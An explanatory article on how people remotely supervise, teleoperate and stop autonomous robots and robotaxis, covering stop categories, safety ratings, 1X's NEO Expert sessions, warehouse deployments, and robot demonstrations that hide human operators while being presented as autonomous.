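# Human supervision, teleoperation fallback and remote stops in early autonomous robot deployments

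## What remote supervision, teleoperation and remote stops are

In remote supervision, a person who is not beside the robot monitors, advises or controls it, or stands ready to stop it. Companies that put humanoids into homes and warehouses, and driverless taxis onto streets, rely on such people because the software running these machines still fails too often to run unsupervised. In the newer robots, much of that software is a policy, a learned model that turns camera images, other sensor readings and an instruction into movements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues note in *Physical AI* (2026) that when a policy fails in the physical world, the robot may end up in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. It then has to recover, end the task safely or get help.

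A humanoid is carrying a mug of hot tea across a kitchen to a man at the table. The gripper closed a little too low, the mug has begun to tilt, and the robot is now leaning over the man's lap. Gao and colleagues use a similar missed grasp as a running example, and they point out that the failure alone doesn't show whether the position estimate was stale, the grip didn't suit the cup, or the movement came late. In this example, the robot's policy was trained on few half-held mugs, and the arm keeps moving forward as it would with a good grip.

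### Four human roles

A remote worker could be doing any of four things, which differ in who starts them and who controls the robot's arm.

The person may only watch the robot. This role starts when the company's shift plan says it does, without any signal from the robot, and the policy keeps full control. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements for human-robot teams and puts the flow of information to the operator in its own category, because an operator who knows what the robot is doing has not yet decided or commanded anything. Watching protects the man at the table only if it leads to action.

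Remote assistance normally begins when the robot's software detects trouble and sends a request. A person answers a question or suggests an action, such as putting the mug on the counter to the robot's left. The robot's software then works out whether and how to do it, and keeps control throughout. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance for automated vehicles as event-driven information or advice, excluding "any immediate safety critical interventions". The safety researcher Philip Koopman explained in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that responsibility for safe operation therefore stays with the vehicle. Frequent calls for help are a cost problem, while the danger is a vehicle that fails to call because it "is driving confused without realizing it". The tilting mug could easily be such a case,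 since software that registers a bad grip as a good one sends no request.

In teleoperation, a person directly commands the robot's movements in place of the policy. The person may take over unasked, or the robot's software may hand over control when it cannot continue, which is called teleoperation fallback. The road equivalent is remote driving. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, follows the engineering society SAE: a remote driver brakes, steers and accelerates in real time, has authority to overrule the automated system, and is not performing driving automation. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because authors use it inconsistently. Company statements probably use it inconsistently too, for anything from a typed hint to full control of both arms.

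Pressing a stop is the crudest of the four. The person starts it alone, at any moment, with a button that signals the robot by radio or over a network. After that, neither the policy nor the person steers. Circuits on the robot bring the joints to rest in a way the maker fixed beforehand, so the person cannot choose where the mug ends up.

Regulators have not settled the meaning of these terms, even for cars. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) sent governments a draft regulation on automated driving systems, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. The draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, "remote termination", according to a proposal for its next version summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*.

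### Safe states and kinds of stop

Stopping a robot might not protect the person near it. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) defines a safe state as a condition in which the robot "does not present an impending hazard". A humanoid that has frozen with a tilting mug of hot tea above someone's lap still presents one. The definition therefore has to cover the robot's surroundings as well as the robot, and the risk of harm has to be acceptably low and stay low without further action. In this example, the mug would have to be upright on the counter with the gripper clear of it.

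Stopping safely is easier for a car than for a humanoid that needs motor power to stay upright, because a car stays put once it has stopped with its parking brake on. A car that cannot continue its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. How and where it stops depends on the road and the fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar (a laser range sensor) might halt on the spot. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, UN drafters expect the vehicle to end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, and they accept a traffic lane as one possible place to stop. Some risk remains, because another driver can still hit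 a car stopped in a lane.

AVSC (2023), an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, describes a driving system that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself and can request remote guidance. A slow or absent helper then delays the vehicle on the road but does not prevent it from stopping.

Safety engineers classify stops by what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, to prevent or reduce harm. A safeguard such as a scanner, light curtain or door switch triggers a protective stop automatically. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, treats protective stops as part of ordinary operation, after which the robot may resume without anyone touching it, and reserves the red button for emergencies.

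A remote stop belongs in the same category as an emergency stop. Doosan Robotics, a Korean maker of robot arms, tells its customers to use the emergency stop as a complementary measure and not as a safeguard. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, advises against using complementary measures as the primary protection against any risk initially rated medium or higher. Engineers should first design the hazard out or protect people from it with a guard or sensor, and use the emergency stop for the risk that remains. OSHA wrote this for factories. If the same rule applied in kitchens, no company could use a remote operator's stop button as its main reason for calling a tea-carrying humanoid safe.

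What happens to the motors is a separate matter, and the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts it into three stop categories:

- **Category 0** cuts motor power at once, and the machine comes to rest however its brakes, friction and gravity allow. Universal Robots' arms use it when an internal check finds a fault.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the motors slow the machine down, then cuts it. Digit, the two-legged warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, has a stop of this kind, which Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) lists among its recent safety features.
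- **Category 2** slows the machine in the same controlled way but leaves the power on, so that the motors hold position. A worker who steps into a scanner's field can set one off, and the arm waits under monitoring until the worker leaves.

None of the three stop categories makes the robot put the mug down. A category 0 stop may let the arm sag, and a category 2 stop holds the mug at the angle it had reached.

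### What a safety rating measures

A function is safety-rated if someone has shown, under a functional safety standard, that it fails dangerously no more often than a stated rate. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed. For example, a relay in a stop circuit may weld shut unnoticed, so that pressing the stop button does not cut power. Engineers use two scales, the safety integrity level (SIL) of the IEC standards and the performance level (PL) of ISO 13849-1, which runs from a to e. For functions in continuous or frequent use, the levels correspond roughly as follows.

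| SIL | PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b and c | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Universal Robots certifies its safety functions to PL d, and Digit's safety controller provides functions at the same level. Makers commonly reach this level with two channels that monitor each other, so that a single fault cannot disable the function. (This architecture is known as Category 3, which is unrelated to the stop categories.) At the highest failure rate PL d allows, a function on one robot running continuously would fail dangerously about once every 114 years. A thousand robots running round the clock accumulate about 8.8 million hours a year, so at PL d each such function would fail dangerously about one to nine times a year across the fleet.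 Such a failure hurts someone only if the function is needed before the fault is found or repaired.

### Why the policy sits outside the rating

Engineers can calculate these rates because they know how often relays and processors fail, how the channels back each other up, and exactly what the function must do. "When this input opens, remove power" is a complete specification. A learned policy can't be checked against a full list of requirements, because nobody can write down the correct movement for every kitchen and every mug. Its failures also don't come mainly from parts wearing out. Gao and colleagues observe that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. The failure rate therefore depends on the kitchen the robot works in. By contrast, OSHA describes the movement of traditional factory robots as predictable as long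 as the workpiece and the environment stay constant.

A company might skip the analysis and count operating hours instead. If dangerous failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, the company needs about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure. That is 3 million hours for the upper edge of PL d and 30 million for the upper edge of SIL 3. A thousand robots running nonstop would need four months for the first and almost three and a half years for the second. A mature product with a large fleet could plausibly log these hours. But a single dangerous failure lengthens the test, and a retrained policy is strictly a new product, so its count starts at zero. The hours are also weak evidence about homes unlike those in the sample. Developers who often retrain robots that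 still drop things cannot currently produce this evidence.

ISO lists wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards that a maker must consider, along with people and animals jumping in front of the robot. It seems right for a safety argument to treat today's policies the same way, as something that can go wrong and that something else has to protect against.

Makers therefore put a safety layer beneath the policy, made of simple, separately certified hardware and software that can limit or stop the robot whatever the policy commands. On a Universal Robots arm, this layer can cap speed, force and momentum and keep the tool inside set boundaries. Agility gives Digit an emergency stop button as well as a safety controller, and according to Automation World the robot still has to work inside defined zones. Engineers can certify such a layer because it only compares a few measurements with fixed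 limits, but this also means it misses many hazards. For example, it applies the same speed limit whether the robot is carrying an empty mug or one full of hot tea. People have to handle the hazards the limits miss, and in a private home, where there is no fence or trained co-worker, they often do so remotely.

People supervising robots used to stand much closer to them. A worker programming an industrial arm holds a portable control box called a teach pendant, and may work within the robot's reach while it moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The pendant has a three-position enabling switch, and the robot moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if the worker lets go in surprise or clenches in panic. Robotaxi companies moved the human helper out of sight of the vehicle, and by 2023 their industry had a written best practice for remote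 assistance. Humanoids came next, under rules made for other machines. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. In mid-2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft.

A robot controlled with a pendant stops unless the worker keeps permitting it to move, whereas a robot with a remote stop button keeps moving until somebody acts. A timer that halts the robot when the connection drops restores part of the pendant's protection, but it doesn't detect an inattentive supervisor. Human-factors experts have warned a UN working party against assuming that remote handling is a viable backup for an automated vehicle in trouble. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, they saw a lack of evidence that anyone could safely operate vehicles remotely on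 public roads, and they wanted a separate safety case for each application.

Whether a remote supervisor can prevent harm depends largely on the time budget, the interval between the first sign of a hazard and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. In that time, the supervisor has to notice the hazard, decide to stop the robot and press the button, the signal has to arrive, and the robot has to come to rest. A mug that slips from the gripper half a metre above a lap lands in about a third of a second. A robot walking towards a staircase with a tray may leave the supervisor several seconds, and one that has stopped in a doorway may leave minutes.

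## Who watches home and warehouse humanoids

A supervisor can use those seconds only if they are watching when the hazard begins. 1X, a Californian company, plans to have its workers take control of its home humanoid, NEO, in sessions that the owner books, but its description of the service doesn't mention anyone watching between sessions. Warehouse companies keep people out of the robot's work area, so it matters less whether anyone is watching.

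Few humanoids do useful work yet. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025 and that the number actually working is in the low thousands, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027, citing problems with hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Most information about supervising humanoids therefore comes from a few sites and from companies that sell the robots.

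### How 1X's Expert Mode works

1X's home humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026). 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy" on its order page, *NEO*. *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) concluded from early reports that this excludes almost every real chore, including putting away dishes and folding laundry. For those chores, the owner can book a 1X employee, whom the company calls an Expert.

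The owner opens an app, picks a time and lists the chores that NEO can't do alone. The Jerusalem Post reported that the owner also has to agree to let a human operator control the robot and see the home through its cameras.

At the agreed time, the Expert puts on a Quest 3, a consumer virtual-reality headset, and holds a motion controller in each hand. The headset shows the view from NEO's head cameras, and the Expert's movements control the robot. The Expert can also hear the home through NEO's microphones. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO's ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take over, and that the owner can end the session at any time.

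Two settings limit what the Expert can reach or see. The owner can declare parts of the home no-go zones, and software can blur people in the video. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) listed both settings when preorders opened. A robot barred from the bedroom can still point its cameras through an open door, unless the software masks that part of the picture too. The blur can hide only so much, because the Expert has to steer around the people it covers.

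1X writes that the Expert will "remotely supervise" NEO. An Expert who moves the robot's arms is teleoperating it, but this isn't quite a teleoperation fallback, because the handover happens at a scheduled time rather than in response to a failure. If NEO drops a glass at three in the afternoon and the session starts at six, no Expert is there to notice, though the owner might be. 1X lets owners monitor NEO from the app and pilot it from anywhere with a phone and a VR headset. This makes the owner a second remote supervisor, probably an untrained one who is busy with something else.

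### What the Wall Street Journal saw

NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it in October 2025, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. A person in a headset controlled it throughout. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes Stern as writing that NEO nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt. The robot also struggled to open a refrigerator door, according to Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of ‘Robotics Slop’*.

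Critics took the test as evidence that NEO isn't autonomous. It also shows problems with teleoperation, since a human was in control during all of these troubles. Road to VR blames the equipment. A consumer headset doesn't let the operator feel whether a surface is soft or hard, so the work is like pouring wine with numb hands, and there is probably some delay as well. The near fall is more worrying than the slow folding. An operator with a headset and two controllers can't directly balance a pair of legs, so the robot's own software presumably has to do it even during teleoperation. Putting a person in control therefore removes only some of the policy's mistakes.

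Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told the Journal that NEO would do most things in the home autonomously once it shipped, though the quality would vary at first, but BGR put the limit at tasks of about 30 seconds. 1X (2026) announced a model in January 2026 that is meant to let NEO attempt chores with objects and in rooms it has never encountered. The model was trained on internet video and then on robot data. If it works, owners will need to book fewer sessions, but NEO will also be trying things for the first time when no Expert is connected.

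### Whether customers have NEOs yet

By early November 2026, there was no public sign that 1X had begun delivering its NEO robot to customers. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, reports that customers booked 10,000 robots within five days of the launch and repeats the promise to ship the first ones in 2026. At that point, the first robots off the line were going to 1X's own staff for testing in homes. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for deliveries to private customers. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming", although some employees already used a detached NEO head to run their televisions.

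Most experience with these robots so far comes from the manufacturer's own employees. They know what the robot can't do and can ask a colleague when it behaves oddly, so their use is an easier test than a household with young children, pets and no engineer.

### What protects people in a home

An Expert is there to get a chore done. While folding a shirt, the Expert watches the shirt through forward-facing cameras in NEO's head, so a child who crawls up behind the robot may never appear in the picture. The Expert might notice a hazard and react, but 1X presents the service as help with tasks and training for the robot, not as safety monitoring.

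So the protection has to be in the robot and in the rules for using it. Børnich says that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, which would rule out the mug of hot tea. Removing a hazard comes first in OSHA's order of measures, ahead of any button. How well the rule works depends on who applies it, and an operator could mistake hot tea for cold as easily as the robot's policy could, because the two look much the same on camera.

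1X also wraps NEO in a soft polymer lattice, covers the joints so they can't pinch fingers, and drives the limbs with light tendons. The order page gives a head injury criterion below 250, a crash-test score based on how hard and how long a blow accelerates the head. US car rules allow up to 700 for an adult dummy. The page doesn't state which part of NEO delivers the blow or at what speed, so the number is hard to use. The page also lists a hand speed of 8 metres per second, 32 times the limit for an industrial arm that a worker is programming at close range. At that speed, a hand covers half a metre in about six hundredths of a second, too fast for a remote person to intervene. A cap on hand speed near people would help much more than a watcher, but 1X does not say whether NEO has one.

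It is also unclear where such a cap would run. *NEO Factory* describes an Nvidia computer inside the robot that handles "safety-critical functions" along with perception and decision-making. Running these on board is sensible because they keep working when the home's wifi drops, but a safety function that shares its computer with the policy is harder to certify than a simple, separate safety layer. Even good padding protects a child less when a 30-kilogram robot has fallen on top of them.

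### The privacy cost

During a session, a stranger sees and hears the inside of the home, and 1X may use the video to train later versions of the policy. Børnich told the Journal that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 does so because they are "okay with that social contract", since 1X can't improve the product without their data. Owners can choose how much to share, and the robot becomes more useful as they share more.

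TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's FAQ, which says that the company doesn't use the data to build profiles of owners or sell it, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. According to Gizmodo, the Experts are 1X employees "physically present in the USA". Børnich called the arrangement safer than hiring a cleaner. Gizmodo disagreed, arguing that a customer can vet a cleaner personally and that cleaners don't wear cameras. The Jerusalem Post reported that Børnich has also conceded that some risk of a security breach remains. An intruder who took control of a teleoperated robot could handle objects in the home as well as see inside it.

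Owners can opt out of letting 1X train on the video, but an Expert still has to see the video to fold laundry remotely. Guests and children haven't consented, and the robot's blue ears warn only people who know what the color means.

Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, thinks customers may accept the bargain anyway. He cites Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the robotaxi company Cruise and now builds home robots. Vogt compares the bargain to Airbnb and Uber, which raised privacy worries but became ordinary because they were cheap and convenient. Crowe thinks 1X should sell NEO openly as a robot operated by remote cleaners, with clear notice of when a person is driving. This seems more honest than promising autonomy and then booking an Expert for most of the chores, though it would also mean more hours with a stranger operating the robot in the home.

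In homes, privacy conflicts with remote safety supervision. Booked sessions, blurred faces and closed-off rooms all reduce what an outsider can see, while a supervisor expected to catch hazards at any hour would need a constant camera feed, which few households would want. A maker that takes privacy seriously probably has to assume that nobody is watching most of the time and make the robot safe without supervision.

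### Digit and the separated work area

Agility's Digit carries plastic totes and similar loads in warehouses and factories, where it still has to work inside defined zones. Such zones usually combine fencing with scanners or light curtains that trigger a protective stop when someone crosses the boundary, so nobody has to notice the person, either on site or remotely.

Engineers set the boundary far enough away that the robot stops before a person can reach it. They commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so if a robot takes one second to stop after detecting someone, the boundary has to be at least 1.6 metres from anything dangerous. They add an allowance for an outstretched arm and, if the robot can topple, for the length of its fall. A kitchen doesn't have enough floor space for such a zone.

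Staff then handle whatever the robot can't. If Digit drops a tote or loses its way, a worker on the floor can fix the problem, and Agility's cloud software, Arc, lets people manage the robots from a screen. A slow response reduces the customer's throughput but rarely endangers anybody. However, if a colleague at a screen restarted Digit while a worker was inside the fence picking up the tote, the fence would not protect that worker. Safety engineers therefore normally put the restart button outside the fenced zone, where the person pressing it can see the whole area.

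This arrangement has a limited track record. Agility has commitments for nine facilities, but customers have confirmed only one deployment, and its flagship customer has three robots, according to Nexithon Technologies. Agility reported $174,362 in revenue for the first half of 2026 and sold no robots in that time. In November 2025 it announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at logistics company GXO's warehouse in Georgia. That figure shows that Digit has done real work, but not how many hours it ran or how often people intervened. Nexithon judges that the contracts are real but the deployed hours have yet to come.

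### What operators do all day

Figure, another Californian humanoid maker, reported in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Its targets were a placement success rate above 99 percent and zero human interventions per shift, which are somewhat at odds. At 72 parts an hour, a success rate of exactly 99 percent would leave about seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift, and a person would have to deal with any that the robot could not fix. The operating time is also short by the standards of functional safety. Proving from operating time alone that the robots meet even the highest dangerous failure rate allowed under PL d would take about 2,400 times as many hours.

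The clearest account of an operator's day comes from Rest of World, which visited a remote-operations office in Manila in 2025. About 60 people there look after robots that restock drinks in the back rooms of more than 300 Japanese convenience stores. The robots are built by the Tokyo company Telexistence, and each worker monitors around 50 of them. When a robot drops a can or bottle, the worker puts on a headset and uses a pair of joysticks to recover it. The robots have no legs, so they aren't full humanoids, but humanoid makers hope to reach this kind of supervision.

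Such interventions are necessary about 4 percent of the time. This probably means about one attempt in 25, because if it meant 4 percent of working time, two of a worker's 50 robots would need help at any given moment, which is more than one person can give. On that reading, the worker spends most of the shift watching screens on which nothing goes wrong, with occasional short periods of delicate handwork. A dropped can is already on the floor by the time the worker reaches for the headset, but this hardly matters in a stockroom without shoppers.

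Operators also produce training data. While a person drives a robot, its computer records the camera images and the person's movements at each moment. Engineers then train the policy to predict the movements from the images, so that it acts as the operator would have. Smooth demonstrations are of limited use because they rarely include problems such as a half-held mug or a shirt that has slid off the table. An operator who takes over in the middle of a failure supplies these missing examples. According to BGR, the Chinese maker Unitree also tells its customers that most tasks will need teleoperation so that the robots can learn. 1X's own factory robots collect data while they stock parts for the assembly workers.

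An Expert who is there partly to produce data may do better to let a policy that is performing poorly run for a while before correcting it, whereas someone guarding against injury should stop the robot at the first doubt. One person could do both jobs, but the company would have to state explicitly which comes first.

### How much help the robots still need

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success in a proof of concept. At one pick a minute, that would mean a failure about every 25 minutes, which gives an idea of how often a person would still have to step in. If a chore had ten steps, each with an independent 96 percent chance of success, the robot would complete all ten about 66 percent of the time. Folding a basket of laundry takes many more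 than ten steps, though a robot that can try again after a failure would do better than this calculation suggests.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That success rate is impressive for a model not built specifically for robots, but far too low for unsupervised work in a home.

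Neither figure measures danger. A part that stays in its bin counts as a failure and hurts no one, while a robot can finish its task and still knock somebody over on the way. These success rates help a company estimate how many operators it needs for task help. To judge whether a person nearby is safe, it has to look at what remains when the operators are looking elsewhere:

| Site | Who watches | What they can do | What keeps people safe if nobody is watching |
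|---|---|---|---|
| Home with NEO, during a booked session | A 1X Expert in a VR headset; perhaps the owner | The Expert teleoperates the robot; the owner can end the session | Soft, light body; no hot, sharp or overly heavy objects |
| Home with NEO, between sessions | Nobody at 1X, as far as its description goes; the owner, if the app is open | The owner can monitor or pilot the robot | The same body and the same rule about objects |
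| Warehouse with Digit | Staff on site and at a screen | Clear faults, manage and restart the robot | A separated work zone, with a protective stop when someone enters |
| Japanese store with a Telexistence robot | A worker in Manila with about 50 robots | Teleoperate the arm to recover dropped goods | A back room without shoppers, though store staff still go in |

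## The human role in robot demonstrations presented as autonomous

Most prospective buyers first see a humanoid in a video or at a staged event, where the people helping it are often out of sight. Someone may be steering the robot, choosing its tasks, tidying up between attempts or standing by with a stop button. The demonstration can still show some of what the robot can do by itself, but how much it shows depends on what that person did.

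To do a job alone, a robot needs suitable hardware, low-level control and judgement. The hardware has to be strong, fast and durable enough for the job. Low-level control keeps the robot upright and turns an intended movement into commands for each joint. Judgement means working out from camera images what to do next and noticing when things go wrong. A hidden operator can supply all of the judgement while the robot's own hardware and low-level control do the rest.

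### What the person behind the robot may be doing

In full teleoperation, a person remotely controls the robot's arms and hands throughout the task. A video of such a demonstration shows that the hardware can do the task and usually that the balance software works. It is not evidence of the robot's judgement, because the operator identified the objects, chose how to grip them and corrected the mistakes.

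Engineers can also have the robot replay a recorded motion. They might record a person doing a kick, fit the movement to the robot's proportions, and train a controller in simulation to follow it without falling over. A backflip made this way takes good hardware and excellent low-level control, because the controller has to correct small errors many times a second. But the robot may not be using its cameras at all, in which case it would miss the landing mat if someone moved it a metre to the left. The journalist James Vincent told Science Friday that Nvidia's director of robotics calls this the "blind gymnast" phenomenon.

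Viewers tend to read too much into videos of robot demonstrations. Agility Robotics co-founder Jonathan Hurst explained in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dancing robot arm may just look cool, but a humanoid doing the same dance invites more misleading assumptions.

A person can also help in a subtler way, by choosing the robot's next task. The person types "pick up the towel", waits, and then types "put it in the basket". The robot may carry out each step by itself, which is good evidence that it can see the towel and decide how to grasp it. The video doesn't show whether the robot could plan the whole chore or tell when the chore was finished. The person also knows what the robot is bad at and can avoid asking for it.

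Between takes, a crew may put a shirt back on the table, pick up a dropped mug and return the robot to its starting position. Each attempt is still genuine, but viewers don't learn whether the robot can recover from its own mistakes, as it would need to in a home with no crew to reset the scene.

Editors can also publish only the best of many filmed attempts. A robot that succeeds once in 20 tries has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 45 tries. The published take shows that success is possible, which matters for a task no robot has done before, but viewers can learn almost nothing from it about how often the robot succeeds.

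A minder may stand near the robot with a stop button, which is a sensible precaution around people. If the minder never presses it, the demonstration is no less autonomous. If the minder presses it and the editor cuts that moment, viewers miss the most useful evidence about safety.

### Tesla's Optimus

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in Burbank, California, on 10 October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the crowd that the robot could babysit their children, and did not mention any remote operators in his webcast remarks. Days later, people familiar with the event told Bloomberg that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). The robots used AI to walk on their own. One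 of the sources said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, too late to get the software ready.

When a guest asked an Optimus robot whether someone was controlling it remotely, a voice from the robot replied, "Today, I am assisted by a human." Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* also cites the news site Electrek's observation that a Tesla employee with a signalling device stayed near each robot. The device may have been a stop button.

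*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) sorts robot control into pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated, but Optimus combined at least two of these that evening. It walked autonomously, while people teleoperated much of what it did with guests. The event therefore showed that the hardware could move through a crowd and handle a drink, and that the low-level control could keep the robot walking. It showed very little about the judgement that babysitting requires. Guests standing next to the robots couldn't reliably tell whether they were being teleoperated, and the investor Gene Munster later wrote that he had been "fooled".

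In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus robot was handing out water bottles at a company event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". A video posted to Reddit shows it knocking some bottles off the table, raising both hands towards its head and falling backwards. Many viewers thought the robot was copying an operator taking off a VR headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reported that the cause was unknown and that Tesla had not immediately responded to questions.

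Teleoperation seems the most likely explanation, given the gesture and Tesla's use of remote operators at "We, Robot", but the clip doesn't prove it. Tesla has also trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and VR headsets, and a policy trained on carelessly trimmed recordings could have learned to end a session with the motion of removing a headset. The robot might also have raised its arms in a failed attempt to regain balance. The video does show that the robot fell over at a public event, which is a failure of low-level control under any of these explanations. If an operator did take off a headset, there was a second failure, because the software passed the movement on to the robot when it should have detected that the operator was leaving. The enabling switch on a teach pendant is meant to guard against this kind of failure.

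Musk has denied teleoperation in other cases. After an Optimus did kung fu with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere in October 2025, he told investors that "nobody was controlling it". If true, there was no remote operator, but the robot may have been running a recorded routine. A year later, Musk himself argued that many humanoid demonstrations only run scripts that wouldn't hold up in the real world. Lambert reported that Musk promised to release a video within a month or two of Optimus doing tasks that weren't pre-programmed.

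### Unitree's H2-X

On 21 October 2026, Unitree released a video of the H2-X, a humanoid it presents as a bodyguard. The robot flips over cars, leaps off a four-metre platform, disarms an attacker holding a knife and lifts the front of a car off a trapped dummy. The video doesn't make clear who or what was in control. Landymore (2026), in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*, wrote that the robot might have been acting on its own, under remote control or running pre-programmed moves.

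The acrobatics could plausibly be recorded routines, since the cars and the platform were in known positions. Even the knife fight could be recorded if the actor followed a choreography. Either way, the video suggests the machine is very strong and agile, but it is poor evidence that the robot can recognise an attack and use the right amount of force, which is what a bodyguard needs most. In one scene, the robot saves a child-sized dummy from a slowly moving car by diving into the dummy and sending it flying onto the pavement. Landymore thought a real child would have suffered brain damage.

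The next day, an H2-X failed a side flip in front of an audience in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). The failure shows why a polished video can't be used to judge how often a robot fails, though one failure isn't enough to calculate a rate.

Unitree advises onlookers to stay two to three metres away, according to Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026). The new robot is based on the standard H2, which is about 1.8 metres tall, so two metres is only slightly farther than it would reach if it fell over. Keeping this distance from people would also prevent the robot from doing much of a bodyguard's job.

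### Figure's livestream and the labelling of videos

Figure was more open in May 2026, when it livestreamed its humanoids sorting packages. The robots were scheduled to run for eight hours but ran for nearly 40, sorting almost 50,000 packages with no reported failures, according to *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026). Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said the robots were fully autonomous and decided what to do from camera input.

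Some viewers didn't believe the robots were autonomous. When one seemed to touch its head, they took this as a sign of another operator adjusting a headset. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* rightly found the argument unconvincing. A gesture is weak evidence when a policy may have learned its movements from people. But a livestream alone can't rule out remote operators working in shifts, so the claim of autonomy still rests mostly on Figure's word.

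The run rules out best-take selection and is good evidence of endurance. In a separate ten-hour contest, a Figure robot sorted 12,732 packages against a human intern's 12,924, according to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. The task was narrow, though. An investor explained in humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* that the conveyor was a large loop that kept bringing back the same packages. Forty hours is also short. By the same arithmetic as for dangerous failures, 40 hours without an intervention would show with 95 percent confidence only that the true intervention rate is below about one every 13 hours.

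Labels on videos are patchy. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six makers on 28 October 2026, to see whether the video or the maker's own page stated that the robot was acting by itself. It found:

| Label | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 3 | Figure |
| Partly labelled | 1 | AGIBOT |
| Nothing stated | 5 | Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree, UBTECH |
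| Not checked | 1 | 1X |

Ten videos are too few to support a percentage for the industry. Token Runner doesn't explain how it chose them, and it calls them the makers' most-watched videos although only four had passed a million views on YouTube. All three clear labels come from one company. The count does support the more modest conclusion that several leading makers publish popular videos without stating who is in control.

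Makers can label their videos when they want to. Unitree marked another clip "Fully Autonomous" in September 2026, a few weeks before it released the H2-X video without a label. 1X, which openly relies on teleoperation for many of NEO's chores, marked two scenes in its launch video as autonomous, but the text of its post on X, which had 69 million impressions, had no label. A label is only the maker's claim, but journalists, customers and regulators can later check a specific claim.

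### Evidence that would settle a claim of autonomy

No single kind of evidence rules out every form of human help. A company that wanted to convince a sceptic would have to combine several:

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous footage of the robot and everything around it | Best-take selection, resets off camera | A remote operator or a recorded routine |
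| A complete log of commands and interventions | Teleoperation, a person choosing the tasks | Whether the company left something out |
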